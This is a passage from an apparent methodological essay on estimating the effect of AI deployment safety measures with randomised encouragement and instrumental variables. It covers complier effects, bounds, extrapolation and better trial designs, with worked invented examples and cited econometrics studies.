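A six-month rollout will probably overlap with the release of a new model. If the model raises the incident rate by the same amount in every group, the comparison of changes removes its effect. But suppose the group reached first relies more on agents, so the new model raises its incident rate by 1.1 points and the waiting group's by only 0.5. Without the message, the first group's rate would have gone from 11.6% to 12.7%. The true complier effect is then −1.8 / 0.30, or −6 points, but the developer still calculates −4. Randomizing the dates prevents this error on average, though with a dozen groups, chance can easily put the heaviest agent users near the front. The release may also change how well the safety measure works, in which case estimates from before and after the release measure different effects and are worth reporting separately.

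The order of the rollout can also bias the estimate. A developer may reasonably start with its riskiest customers, which is a problem only if their higher risk is temporary. Suppose the developer picks the first group because incidents there have just jumped, and 0.6 points of its 11.6% incident rate would have disappeared anyway. The message then accounts for only half of the 1.2-point improvement, and the true complier effect is −2. Using a baseline from several months earlier would help.

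If the developer leaves its riskiest customers until last, the waiting groups become riskier on average as the rollout proceeds, and their incidents may follow a different trend. The study also can't produce a separate estimate for the last group, where protection matters most, because no waiting group is left to compare it with.

Attackers can spoil the comparison by leaving the newly protected group for the waiting one, which raises the incident rate the developer uses as its benchmark. In the first invented rollout, the waiting group's rate rose by 0.5 points. If displaced attacks caused that whole rise, the message lowered incidents in the group it reached by 0.7 points, and the ratio should be −2.3 instead of −4. Zhang and colleagues could assume that clusters did not affect each other because the 11 hospitals did not interact, but deployments of one AI system may share the same attackers.

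Attackers may also learn to get around the measure. If this weakens it everywhere at once, none of the assumptions are violated, and each date's estimate is correct for that date. But an average over the first year would overstate the protection customers have by the end of it. The two-way regression would be especially unreliable here because it assumes that effects stay the same over time.

Carryover is likely with security incidents. An attacker who stole a password in May may use it in July, after the customer has turned the measure on, so the measure will look less effective in its first months than it does later. Zhang and colleagues tested for a related pattern, checking whether consultations and length of stay changed with the time since a hospital's switch or the time it had waited to switch. Only one of 36 comparisons was statistically significant, which is no more than chance would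 produce, but a sample of 11 hospitals was too small to reveal a modest trend.

A developer can sometimes avoid the assumption. If nobody has the measure before the rollout reaches them and nobody turns it off again, the ratio at each date gives the average effect of having turned it on by then, including any effect that has built up since. Raaschou-Pedersen (2026), in *Doubly Robust Instrumented Difference-in-Differences*, shows that under these two conditions the complier effect is a weighted average of the effects that ordinary difference-in-differences estimates. The second condition would fail for a setting like Lockdown Mode, which users can suspend for a single chat.

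## What the complier effect leaves out about protection across all deployments

Suppose the developer in the invented example has avoided every problem described so far. It randomised the message, which affected incidents only through uptake and turned nobody away from the measure. The study shows that the measure halves the compliers' incident rate, from 8% to 4%. Someone at the company now argues for requiring the measure everywhere:

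1. The measure halves incidents among compliers.
2. Compliers resemble the other deployments.
3. So requiring the measure everywhere would halve incidents.

The study supports the first premise, but the second is an added assumption that the theorem does not support. Independence makes the encouraged half resemble the unencouraged half, but it does not make compliers resemble never-takers, who responded differently to the same message. Exclusion and monotonicity restrict how deployments may react to the message, and relevance requires only that some of them react. The ratio would be −4 no matter what incident rate the never-takers would have with the measure on.

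The second premise is also ambiguous, because the measure could lower everyone's incident rate by the same number of percentage points or by the same proportion. For compliers, the two readings agree, since a fall from 8% to 4% is both a 4-point drop and a halving. Never-takers start at 15%, so a 4-point drop would leave them at 11% and a halving would leave them at 7.5%. With the other figures in the example unchanged, universal use would cut incidents by a third on the first reading and by about half on the second. Accepting the premise therefore doesn't settle how much universal use would help, and the study provides no basis for choosing between the two readings.

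### The average effect as a weighted sum

The average effect over all deployments (ATE) compares the incident rate if every deployment had the measure with the rate if none had it. In the notation of the proof, with no defiers, it is

a·(A₁ − A₀) + c·(C₁ − C₀) + n·(N₁ − N₀).

Each kind's effect counts in proportion to its share. With the invented numbers, in percentage points, the sum is

0.10 × (2 − 6) + 0.30 × (4 − 8) + 0.60 × (N₁ − 15).

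The study does not reveal the always-takers' 6% or N₁, the never-takers' rate with the measure. Never-takers make up 60% of deployments, so N₁ matters more. Here are two values it could have:

| | Never-takers gain 1 point | Never-takers gain 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Never-takers' incident rate with the measure | 14% | 5% |
| Overall rate if no deployment had the measure | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Overall rate if every deployment had it | 9.8% | 4.4% |
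| Reduction in incidents | 18% | 63% |
| Average effect over all deployments, in points | −2.2 | −7.6 |
| Complier effect, in points | −4.0 | −4.0 |

The developer's logs would be identical in both cases, because no never-taker has the measure on during the study. The complier effect is nearly twice the average effect in the first case and about half of it in the second, so it can overstate or understate the average effect. Universal use would halve incidents only if the measure lowered the never-takers' rate by 7.3 points. If the measure raised their rate by more than 2.7 points, there would be more incidents with it on in every deployment than with it on in none.

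Never-takers also have most of the remaining incidents. In the encouraged half, 5,200 deployments had an incident, and 4,500 of them (87%) were never-takers. Even if the measure were improved to stop every incident wherever it was on, the incident rate in that half would fall only from 10.4% to 9.0%.

In the influenza experiment, the Wald ratio was a fall of about 12 percentage points in hospitalisations, but compliers were only about 12% of patients, so they contribute about 1.4 points to the average over everybody. Swanson and Hernán (2014), in *Think Globally, Act Globally*, suppose that at most 10% of never-takers would be hospitalised if vaccinated, and at most 10% of always-takers if unvaccinated. Under monotonicity, the effect of vaccinating everybody would then lie between a 7-point fall and a 2-point rise, so the complier effect would overstate the benefit. A 12-point fall across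 all patients was unlikely anyway, because only 9.2% of the patients whose physicians got no reminder were hospitalised. The 10% limits are suggestions, and exclusion is doubtful in this experiment, so the calculation is more useful for understanding complier effects than for judging flu vaccines.

A developer can partly check whether compliers resemble the others. *Simple Tests for Selection Learning More from Instrumental Variables* proposes comparing different kinds of people who have the same treatment status, partly to judge whether generalising beyond compliers is reasonable. In the invented example, the gaps in incident rate between compliers and the other two kinds are far larger than chance would produce with 100,000 deployments, so compliers clearly differ from the rest in their level of risk.

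But the tests compare levels of risk, not the measure's effects. If never-takers had the same 8% incident rate as compliers with the measure off, the comparison would show no difference, but the never-takers' rate with the measure on would still be unknown.

### Why deployments refuse

The reasons for refusing a safety measure can suggest either high or low risk. A fraudster who uses an AI system to write scam messages doesn't want a filter. Nobody reads the developer's messages in a neglected installation, such as an agent still running under a former employee's account. Both deployments are probably riskier than average. But a bank that already runs the system inside an isolated network may decline because its own protection is better.

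Risk alone does not determine how much a deployment would benefit from a compulsory filter. The fraudster is high-risk but would try to get around the filter by rewording requests or moving to another system. The neglected installation may be just as risky and gain a great deal, because nothing else protects it and nobody will interfere with the filter. The bank would gain little because it has few incidents to prevent.

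These differences can produce the two scenarios in the table. Suppose half of the never-takers are well protected, with an incident rate of 4% that the measure would not change, and the other half have a rate of 26%, for an average of 15%. If the risky half are neglected installations and the measure would cut their rate to 6%, the average rate among never-takers would fall by 10 percentage points. If they are malicious operators who would mostly evade the measure, and their rate would fall only to 24%, the average would fall by 1 point.

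The developer can investigate which is closer to the truth by looking at the 30,000 encouraged deployments with the measure off, all of which are never-takers. For each one, it can check whether anyone has opened the settings in the past year, whether the account has broken the developer's usage policies, and what other protections the deployment has. It can also ask the operators why they declined, although a fraudster is unlikely to answer honestly.

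Eager adopters can also benefit less than reluctant ones. Kowalski (2018), in *Behavior within a Clinical Trial and Implications for Mammography Guidelines*, found that women who were more likely to get mammograms were healthier and had higher socioeconomic status. They were also more likely to be overdiagnosed, meaning that screening found a cancer that would never have caused trouble. Over 20 years, overdiagnosis was at least 3.5 times as common among the women most likely to get mammograms, and at least 36% of their cancers were overdiagnosed. An AI safety measure is a different kind of treatment, and customers who refuse it may gain more or less than those who use it, so a developer should not assume that the customers who rush to adopt it are the ones who need it.

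### Which effect a decision depends on

Different decisions change the setting of different deployments, so they depend on different effects:

| Decision | Relevant effect | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep sending the message | Effect of the encouragement | −1.2 points |
| Offer the measure to similar deployments | Complier effect, for those that respond | −4 points |
| Require the measure after messaging everyone | Effect on never-takers | −0.6 or −6.0 points overall |
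| Withdraw the measure after messaging everyone | Effects on always-takers and compliers | +1.6 points overall |
| State the present level of risk | None | 10.4% with the message, 11.6% without |

The effect of the encouragement is enough for the first decision, because recipients who ignore the message now will probably go on ignoring it.

The complier effect is more useful when the developer plans to make the same offer to similar new customers. If only 20% of the new customers respond, instead of 30%, and those who respond benefit as much as the original compliers did, the expected fall in the new customers' overall incident rate is 0.20 × 4, or 0.8 points. In *Better LATE Than Nothing*, Imbens (2009) explains that economists focus on instrumental-variable estimates, rather than on the effect of the instrument itself, because they expect the estimates to generalise better to other settings.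 That expectation is reasonable if the new responders are similar to the original compliers. It would have failed in the earlier variant of the example where the developer switched from a message to a default, because the default brought in customers for whom the measure did nothing.

Once every deployment has received the message, the always-takers and compliers already have the measure on. Requiring it everywhere would therefore change the setting only for never-takers, and the complier effect would play no part in calculating the benefit. The overall incident rate would fall from 10.4% to 9.8% if the measure lowers never-takers' rate by 1 percentage point, and to 4.4% if it lowers their rate by 10. Preventing one incident would take 100 forced deployments in the first case and 10 in the second, compared with 25 among compliers. The burden of the requirement would also fall on never-takers,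 the customers whom the measure inconveniences most.

If the developer had never sent the message, a requirement would also switch the measure on for compliers, which would account for 1.2 points of the fall. Never-takers would still account for most of the fall in the optimistic scenario and a third of it in the pessimistic one. In either case, a requirement might have effects that changing the setting in one deployment does not, for example because attackers could no longer move to unprotected deployments.

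Withdrawing the measure would raise the incident rate from 10.4% to 12.0%. Always-takers account for 0.4 points of this 1.6-point rise, and the study cannot estimate that part.

Each of these effects describes a change in risk rather than its level. "The measure halves incidents among compliers" would be true whether their incident rate fell from 8% to 4% or from 0.008% to 0.004%. A regulator who asks how safe the product is now needs the incident rate, which is 10.4% with the message. If the developer answers with the complier effect, the regulator may not realise that about one deployment in ten still has a serious incident.

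*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that each study specify the population, task, organisational context and AI system its findings apply to, and what further evidence would be needed to extend them. It warns that high stakes create a strong temptation to generalise broadly. The hypothetical developer should therefore report that its estimate covers only 30% of the deployments it randomised. Swanson and Hernán criticise many instrumental-variable studies for not reporting the share of compliers.

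### Traffic, severity and rare catastrophes

So far every deployment has counted equally, regardless of how many users it has. Suppose one complier in ten is a large deployment with 100 times as many users as each of the others. Suppose also that the measure lowers the incident rate by 4.4 points in the small deployments but only 0.4 points in the large ones, perhaps because the large ones already had similar protection. The average over compliers is still a 4-point fall. But the large deployments have 92% of the compliers' users, so weighting each deployment by its number of users gives an average fall of only 0.7 points.

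A developer can estimate a traffic-weighted complier effect by weighting each deployment by its traffic when calculating the encouragement's effects on the outcome and on adoption (the first stage). The weights should come from traffic before the encouragement, because the measure might change how much people use the system. This estimate will be less precise than the unweighted one because it depends largely on a few large deployments. It still leaves out the never-takers, who may include some of the largest customers.

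Severity raises a similar problem. The outcome Y is 1 for a deployment that leaked a single address and also for one that leaked an entire customer database, if both count as serious. Suppose that, without the measure, 7.9% of compliers have an ordinary incident costing $10,000 and 0.1% have a major one costing $5 million. The measure cuts the ordinary incidents to 3.9% and does nothing about the major ones:

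| | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Compliers with an incident | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Expected loss from ordinary incidents, per complier | $790 | $390 |
| Expected loss from major incidents, per complier | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total expected loss, per complier | $5,790 | $5,390 |

The measure halves the incident rate but reduces expected losses by only 7%. If the developer used the loss as its outcome instead of Y, the Wald ratio would estimate the compliers' average saving, but a handful of very expensive incidents would make that estimate extremely noisy. In the invented study, compliers in the encouraged half would have only about 15 major incidents.

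Some harms are too rare to appear in the study. Suppose one never-taker in 200,000 would cause a catastrophe as harmful as 100,000 ordinary incidents during the study period. The study has 60,000 never-takers, so the expected number of catastrophes is 0.3, and there is a 74% chance that none occurs. The expected harm from catastrophes would still be nearly three times the harm from all 11,000 incidents in the study. If a catastrophe did occur, it would add only one to the 11,000 incidents and hardly change any of the incident rates.

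The complier effect is particularly uninformative about a catastrophe. If the operators most likely to cause one are malicious, they are probably never-takers, and the estimate excludes them. If compliers could cause one too, the study has only 15,000 compliers with the measure and 15,000 without it. With no catastrophes in either group, the developer cannot tell a measure that would prevent every catastrophe from one that would prevent none. It has to rely on other evidence, such as tests in which experts try to defeat the measure.

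### Letting the instrument choose the question

Economists have argued for years about whether an effect on compliers is worth estimating. Deaton (2010), in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, imagines the World Bank asking whether new railway stations reduce poverty in Chinese cities. The instrument is the government's designation of some cities as infrastructure zones. The complier effect is the average effect in cities that built a station because of the designation. This generally differs from the average effect over all designated cities and from the average over all cities, and the World Bank may have no use for it.

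Researchers normally decide what they want to know and then choose a method to measure it. Deaton objects that instrumental-variable studies often reverse this order, so that the choice of instrument determines which effect they estimate. He objects to averaging over a group that nobody described in advance, not to the effect being "local", which is a limitation of many methods. The invented developer is open to this criticism because it sent a message for ease of randomisation, not because it particularly wanted to know about customers who click buttons in messages.

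Heckman and Urzúa (2009) make a similar case in *Comparing IV with structural models*. In a passage that Imbens quotes, they complain that the method replaces difficult problems with "an effect" that often answers no interesting economic question. They favour structural models, which explicitly describe how people choose and what the consequences are. Such models need more assumptions, but Heckman and Urzúa argue that researchers can test a key one with data instead of imposing it.

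Replying to earlier versions of both papers, Imbens argues that researchers report the complier effect because the data support it better than an effect for anyone else, not because it is the main effect of interest. His example is a study that used the Vietnam-era draft lottery as an instrument to estimate how military service affected American men's later earnings. If the government wants to compensate men whom the draft forced to serve, the compliers are the right group. If it is considering a more universal draft, it needs to know about the whole population. But if the never-takers were men whose poor health kept them out of the military, nobody observed such men serving, so there is little basis for estimating how service would have affected their earnings.

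Imbens does not object to also reporting the range of possible effects for the whole population. He thinks this range is not enough by itself, because it can be the same whether the treatment helped or harmed the compliers, and a decision maker would want to know which. He would also report estimates for the whole population that rest on extra assumptions, as long as researchers keep them separate from the complier effect. In response, Deaton clarified some points in the published version of his paper but stood by his original arguments.

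Imbens is right that the hypothetical developer knows more with the complier effect than without it. The developer has good evidence that the measure works in some deployments, and a reason to keep offering it. But Deaton's objection is decisive on whether to require the measure, because the complier effect is no help with that decision once everyone has received the message. A developer that expects to face this decision should plan for it before choosing an encouragement.

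Deaton also argues that researchers should find out why effects differ instead of treating the differences as a technical nuisance. A developer could start by reviewing the 4,500 incidents among never-takers in the encouraged half. Suppose the measure works by blocking live web requests. If only 450 of the incidents involved a live request, blocking those requests would have prevented incidents in at most 1.5% of never-takers, compared with up to 12% if 3,600 did. The review would make one of the two scenarios much more plausible than the other, but it would not prove that the measure would have stopped these incidents, because attackers might have found another route.

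In *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, Heckman (2010) looks for a compromise between the two approaches by making explicit the model of choice that the complier effect implicitly assumes. Researchers can then use the complier effect to answer a wider range of policy questions. For a safety measure, this would mean modelling how customers weigh its inconvenience against its protection, and how their benefit varies with their reluctance to adopt it.

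Imbens compares the complier effect to the result of a trial that enrolled only men, which is useful even though it leaves out half the population. The epidemiologists Swanson and Hernán reply that there are two reasons to want that result. One is to decide how to treat men, which works because doctors can tell who is a man, but nobody can tell who is a complier. The other is to extrapolate to women, which requires assuming that the treatment works similarly in both sexes. Researchers often settle for the complier effect because they doubt that the effect is the same for everyone, so they are poorly placed to make that assumption.

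Kennedy, Balakrishnan and G'Sell (2020), in *Sharp Instruments for Classifying Compliers and Generalizing Causal Effects*, show that researchers can sometimes predict accurately who the compliers are. They imagine three instruments, each of which moves 30% of people. With the first, everyone has the same 30% chance of being a complier, whatever their characteristics. With the third, the compliers are exactly the people above a certain value of one characteristic, so the complier effect is the effect in a group that anyone can identify. The second falls in between. Kennedy and colleagues call an instrument "sharp" if characteristics predict compliance well, and they recommend reporting sharpness as well as the share of compliers.

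In the invented example, live browsing does not identify compliers very precisely. Of the 25,500 deployments in each half that used live browsing, 3,000 are compliers, or 12%. Of the 24,500 that did not, 12,000 are compliers, or 49%. Since both shares are below half, the rule with the fewest wrong guesses from live browsing alone would label no deployment a complier. The developer could still use the difference to aim its messages at customers who don't use live browsing, and more characteristics might improve the predictions. But even with a complete list of the compliers, the developer would not know what the measure would do for the never-takers.

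## Bounds, extrapolation and better designs for reaching the other deployments

No never-taker in the invented study has the measure on. But the never-takers' incident rate with the measure must lie between 0% and 100%, and that alone limits what the average effect over all deployments can be. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach in papers from 1989 onwards. The analyst calculates bounds, the lowest and highest values that the data and the stated assumptions allow, instead of adding assumptions until the data give a single answer.

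### Bounds from the message study

The always-takers' rate without the measure is also unknown. Setting both rates to their extremes gives the bounds, in percentage points:

| Kind | Share | Rate with the measure | Rate without it | Lowest contribution | Highest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 10% | 2% | 0% to 100% | −9.8 | +0.2 |
| Compliers | 30% | 4% | 8% | −1.2 | −1.2 |
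| Never-takers | 60% | 0% to 100% | 15% | −9.0 | +51.0 |
| All deployments | 100% | | | −20.0 | +50.0 |

The average effect lies between a 20-point fall and a 50-point rise. The range is 70 points wide because 70% of deployments are not compliers, and for them the study measures only one of the two rates. Kennedy and colleagues credit Balke and Pearl with noticing that the width always equals the share of non-compliers. A developer that left the message out of its analysis and used only the settings and incidents would get a range from a 34.4-point fall to a 65.6-point rise. Without an instrument or further assumptions, the range is always 100 points wide and includes zero.

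These bounds hold even if there are defiers, because they can be calculated without sorting deployments into kinds. In the encouraged half, 1.4% of deployments had the measure on and an incident, and 60% had it off. If every deployment had the measure on, the incident rate would be between 1.4% and 61.4%. In the unencouraged half, 11.4% had the measure off and an incident, and 10% had it on, so the rate with the measure off everywhere would be between 11.4% and 21.4%. Subtracting opposite ends of these ranges gives −20 and +50 again. Balke and Pearl's method uses the data more fully and can give narrower bounds, but it gives the same ones when the data satisfy the inequalities described earlier, as they do here.

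A developer may want to compare requiring the measure everywhere with leaving deployments unencouraged, since it rarely has to choose between using it everywhere and using it nowhere. The incident rate without encouragement is known to be 11.6%, and the rate under the requirement lies between 1.4% and 61.4%. The effect of the requirement therefore lies between 1.4 − 11.6 = −10.2 points and 61.4 − 11.6 = +49.8 points. At the upper end, every never-taker would have an incident with the measure on, which is absurd for any real safety measure but consistent with the logs.

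The developer can also assume that the measure never causes an incident. The never-takers' incident rate with the measure is then at most 15%, and the requirement would lower the overall rate by between 1.2 and 10.2 points, preventing between 10% and 88% of incidents. The smallest possible fall equals the effect of the message, because the never-takers may not benefit at all, leaving only the compliers' benefit. In a study of this size, sampling error at each end of the range is at most half a point, so more data would hardly narrow the range.

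The extra assumption matters even more when incidents are rarer. If only 1 unencouraged deployment in 1,000 had an incident, the bounds without the assumption would still allow a rise of about 60 points. With the assumption, the requirement would again prevent between 10% and 88% of incidents.

### When a safety measure can cause incidents

The assumption can fail in several ways. An automated check may replace something better, such as the careful reviewer of a coding agent's commands. Operators who trust the measure may give the system riskier work. If a restricted mode breaks a team's tools, the team may move its work to personal accounts that nobody monitors. A filter that stops a chatbot from discussing suicide may also stop it from giving a crisis line's number.

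The compliers' results are weak evidence against such failures among never-takers, who may have refused because they expected the measure to make things worse. The developer has to judge each measure separately. Blocking live web requests seems unlikely to leak data itself, but replacing human approval could plausibly let through a command that a person would have stopped.

A weaker assumption is enough for the decision. The requirement lowers the overall incident rate, compared with sending no message, as long as the never-takers' rate rises by less than 2 points on average. A 2-point rise among the never-takers, which are 60% of deployments, would cancel the 1.2-point reduction in the overall rate from the compliers. The developer could therefore harm some never-takers and still lower the overall rate.

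### Ordering deployments by reluctance

To narrow the bounds further, the developer needs a way to reason from compliers to never-takers. Heckman and the economist Edward Vytlacil proposed one that orders deployments by reluctance, starting with those most willing to use the measure. If uptake is 10%, the first 10% in this order have the measure on. A message that raises uptake to 40% brings in the next 30%. Vytlacil proved in 2002 that assuming such an order exists is equivalent to the usual monotonicity assumption.

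The marginal treatment effect is the measure's average effect on deployments at a given point in the line. The complier effect is the average of the marginal effects between 10% and 40%, and the average effect over all deployments is the average along the whole line. For a requirement imposed after the message, the developer needs the average from 40% to the end. Mogstad and Torgovitsky (2017), in *Identification and Extrapolation with Instrumental Variables*, point out that this last average suits a mandate, but many policies only make a choice more or less attractive. The effect of those policies depends on the marginal effects in the stretch of the line where deployments change their choice.

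With a stronger push, the developer can observe a further stretch. Suppose it divides its deployments at random into three groups:

| | Uptake | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 10% | 11.6% |
| Message | 40% | 10.4% |
| Message plus account credit | 60% | 10.0% |

The message's compliers gain 1.2 / 0.30 = 4 points, as before. The credit brings in another 20% of deployments and lowers the incident rate by another 0.4 points, so these compliers gain 0.4 / 0.20 = 2 points. This assumes that the credit affects incidents only through uptake, and that every deployment that responds to the message alone also responds to the message plus credit.

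Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Design-based nested instrumental variable analysis*, used this approach on an American cancer-screening trial. One health system simplified its consent process in 1997, and uptake among people offered screening rose from 52.2% to 78.9%. Among the 52.2% who would have accepted under either process, screening changed the rate of colorectal cancer by an estimated −0.62 percentage points, with an interval from −1.90 to 0.65. Among the 26.7% who would have accepted only under the simpler process, the estimate was +1.46, with an interval from −1.97 to 4.91. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the more reluctant group benefited less. Enrolment year was not random, so the researchers had to match people who enrolled before and after the change. A developer can avoid that problem by randomising the strength of the encouragement.

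### What a straight line assumes

The two effects suggest that reluctant deployments gain less. The simplest extrapolation is to order deployments from least to most reluctant and assume that the effect changes linearly along that order. Each group's average effect is then the effect at its midpoint, so the measure's effect is −4 points at 25% of the way through the order and −2 points at 50%. It weakens by 0.8 points for every further 10% of deployments, reaches zero at 75% and becomes harmful beyond that. For the last 40% of deployments, the predicted average effect is a rise of 0.4 points.

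But a straight line can be drawn through any two points, so the data cannot confirm this pattern. The last 40% could include the neglected installations described earlier, which would gain the most. The line also predicts a 5.6-point fall for the always-takers, but in the example they have a 4-point fall.

The extrapolation is also very imprecise. If the three groups share 100,000 deployments equally, the 95% interval for the extra compliers runs from a 4.3-point fall to a 0.3-point rise. Even if the straight line is correct, the prediction for the last 40% magnifies these errors, and its interval runs from about a 5.8-point fall to a 6.6-point rise.

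A slight curve can also make a large difference to the extrapolated effect. Mogstad and Torgovitsky use an illustration loosely based on an experiment in Kenya that randomised subsidies for mosquito nets. Four subsidy levels give uptake of 12%, 29%, 48% and 78%, and they assume that the effect on malaria follows a gentle curve. A straight line through the effects for the two most reluctant groups that the subsidies moved predicts that nets lower malaria by about 7 percentage points among the remaining 22% of people, while the assumed curve gives about 12 points.

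Mogstad, Santos and Torgovitsky (2018), in *Using Instrumental Variables for Inference About Policy Relevant Treatment Parameters*, offer a compromise between a single prediction and the widest bounds. The analyst states some limits on how outcomes vary along the line, and a computer finds the lowest and highest effects that fit both those limits and the data. Suppose the last 40% of the invented deployments have a 15% incident rate with the measure off. The table shows the effect of requiring the measure everywhere, compared with sending no message, in percentage points:

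| Assumption | Effect on the last 40% | Effect of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond those already made | −15 to +85 | −7.6 to +32.4 |
| The measure never causes an incident | −15 to 0 | −7.6 to −1.6 |
| It also never helps a more reluctant deployment more, on average | −2 to 0 | −2.4 to −1.6 |
| The effect follows a straight line | +0.4 | −1.4 |

Most of the third row's apparent precision comes from an assumption that the neglected installations would violate. The straight line also contradicts the second row's assumption, because it makes the measure harmful at its end, so a developer that believes the measure never causes incidents should reject the line.

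Mogstad and colleagues give a similar demonstration with simulated data, in which uptake is 35%, 60% or 70%. They estimate the average effect on people between 35% and 90% of the way along the line, whose true value in the simulation is 0.046. The data alone put it between −0.138 and 0.407. Assuming that outcomes decline with reluctance, both with and without the treatment, narrows the range to between −0.095 and 0.077. Assuming that outcomes also change smoothly narrows it to between 0 and 0.067. They also show that the range widens as the target moves further from the observed uptake, so a modest extrapolation needs weaker assumptions than one to the whole population.

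The developer may not need to go that far. *Policy Learning under Endogeneity Using Instrumental Variables* (Liu, 2026) uses marginal treatment effects to choose whom to encourage when forcing people is unrealistic. In an application to Indonesian data on secondary schooling and wages, the resulting policy gives tuition subsidies to people who face relatively high fees and live fairly near a school. An AI developer could use the same method to choose which customers to offer a credit. If the credit would raise uptake above any level in the study, though, this method also has to rely on a model of marginal treatment effects that the study did not observe.

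### Predicting who the compliers are

Recorded characteristics can narrow the bounds for some customers. In the invented example, 49% of the deployments that don't use live browsing are compliers, so the bounds on that group's average effect are 51 points wide. Among those that do, only 12% are compliers, and the bounds are 88 points wide. The developer can identify both groups in advance, so it could apply a policy to either one.

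Kennedy and colleagues also put a number on sharpness, or how well characteristics predict compliance. If 30% of deployments are compliers, the analyst picks the 30% that seem most likely to be compliers. Sharpness is the share of true compliers in that selection minus the share of non-compliers who end up in it. It is zero if characteristics reveal nothing and 100% if they identify every complier. For the group selected, the width of the bounds on the average effect is

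(1 − share of compliers) × (1 − sharpness).

The share of compliers here is the share among all deployments. It is 30% for all three imaginary instruments mentioned earlier, but their sharpness is 0%, 40% and 100%, so the widths are 70, 42 and 0 points.

In the invented example, the developer would pick 30% of deployments at random from those that don't use live browsing. The selection would include 49% of the compliers and 22% of the others, so sharpness is 27%. The formula gives a width of 51 points, which is still too wide to be very useful.

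Real data can also give wide bounds. Kennedy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with 18,933 voters in six American cities, in which canvassers could reach only some of the people assigned to them. The share of compliers was 30.1% and sharpness was 20.9%. Canvassing raised turnout among compliers by an estimated 5.7 percentage points. For the voters most likely to be compliers, the bounds on the effect ran from a 17.1-point fall to a 38.7-point rise.

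A developer can calculate sharpness before counting any incidents, since the calculation uses only data on encouragement, uptake and deployment characteristics. If a pilot shows low sharpness, the developer can start recording characteristics that might predict which deployments respond, such as how often an administrator opens the settings.

### Estimating the average over all deployments

Oprescu, Cho and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Adaptive Experimentation with Non-Compliance*, go further and estimate a single average effect for the whole population. Their method assumes unconfounded compliance, which means that among units with the same recorded characteristics, the treatment's effect is unrelated to whether a unit is a complier. The analyst can then calculate a Wald ratio for each set of characteristics and average the ratios over everyone instead of only over compliers.

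Suppose the measure lowers the incident rate by 8 points among compliers that use live browsing and by 3 points among other compliers. If 20% of compliers use live browsing, the complier effect is 0.20 × 8 + 0.80 × 3, or a 4-point fall. But 51% of all deployments use it, so the method would estimate an average fall of 0.51 × 8 + 0.49 × 3, or about 5.6 points.

That figure is correct only if never-takers who use live browsing would gain the same 8 points as compliers who use it. Suppose the compliers in this group are careful firms and the never-takers are fraudsters who would evade the measure. If the developer hasn't recorded what distinguishes them, the estimate is wrong, but the logs look the same as they would if it were right. Levis, Bonvini and colleagues describe such assumptions as strong and untestable in *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables*,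 and use measured characteristics to calculate bounds instead.

The method is adaptive because it changes the chance of encouragement as data arrive. After an initial period of fixed randomisation, it estimates how noisy outcomes are with and without the encouragement, and assigns more units to the noisier side. For the invented developer, the best share to encourage is 49%, ignoring differences between customers, so a coin flip would be nearly as good. A bigger problem is that the estimate depends heavily on groups with few compliers. The 8-point figure gets 51% of the weight, even though it would be about four times less precise than the 3-point one if incident rates were similar.

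Oprescu and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on a simulator of TripAdvisor customers. Its estimates were nearly as precise as those of an ideal version given the true relationships. The researchers call the estimator "multiply robust" because it can still give the right answer when some of its statistical models are wrong, but it is not robust to a failure of unconfounded compliance. A developer could report its estimate alongside the bounds, but should not use it as the main evidence for a requirement.

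### Designs that reach further

A better design can replace some of these assumptions with data:

| Design | What it can reveal | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several randomised strengths of push | How the effect changes with reluctance | Credits and a larger sample | Says nothing about deployments that refuse the strongest push |
| Randomised default | The effect on a much larger group | Disruption and complaints | Misses those that switch back |
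| Compulsory use in a random subset | The never-takers' rate with the measure | Broken tools and lost customers | Too small for rare incidents |
| Testing on refusers' kinds of traffic | Whether the measure works against their risks | Engineering time and access to data | Measures performance in tests, not incidents |

Randomising the strength of encouragement works best when each stronger level adds to the one before. Mogstad, Torgovitsky and Walters, in *Policy evaluation with multiple instrumental variables*, warn that the usual monotonicity condition is much more demanding with several instruments. One administrator might click a button in a message but resent a changed default, while another ignores messages and accepts any default. These administrators can't be ranked on a single scale from willing to reluctant. A design with three groups also needs more deployments than one with two,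 because each comparison uses only part of the sample and the extra compliers may be few.

Changing the default can get many more deployments to use the measure at once. In the earlier variant where half of the never-takers left the new default on and gained nothing, only 30% of deployments remain unobserved with the measure. If their incident rate is 15%, a requirement would change the overall rate by between −5.7 and +24.3 points compared with sending no message, or by between −5.7 and −1.2 points if the measure never causes an incident. The developer may not have to pay for credits, but it will have to deal with customers whose tools stop working without warning. A changed default also provides no evidence about how the measure affects deployments that switch back.

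The most direct way to learn how the measure affects never-takers is to require some of them to use it. After the message study, the developer could require the measure for a random 1,000 of the 30,000 never-takers in the encouraged half during the next period and leave the other 29,000 alone. If the measure lowered the never-takers' rate by only 1 point, from 15% to 14%, the 95% interval around the estimate would extend about 2.2 points either side. If it lowered the rate by 10 points, the interval would extend only 1.4 points either side. A trial affecting 1% of all deployments could easily distinguish the pessimistic and optimistic scenarios for never-takers, which no analysis of the original logs can do.

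The main statistical danger is that customers leave. Suppose the measure is useless, and 150 of the 1,000 deployments would have an incident with or without it. If 100 customers cancel, and 60 of them would have had an incident, only 90 incidents remain among 900 deployments. The recorded rate falls from 15% to 10%, so the useless measure appears to prevent a third of incidents. The developer should report how many deployments left each group and recalculate the effect under different assumptions about them. It should also allow exemptions for customers whose work the measure would make impossible. Exempt customers still count in their assigned group, so the trial again has never-takers, but far fewer than before.

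Requiring a protection is easier to justify than withholding one. To learn the always-takers' rate without the measure, the developer would have to switch it off for customers who had chosen it. The developer needs that rate to estimate the average effect over all deployments, but not to decide whether to require the measure, so it can usually leave the rate unknown.

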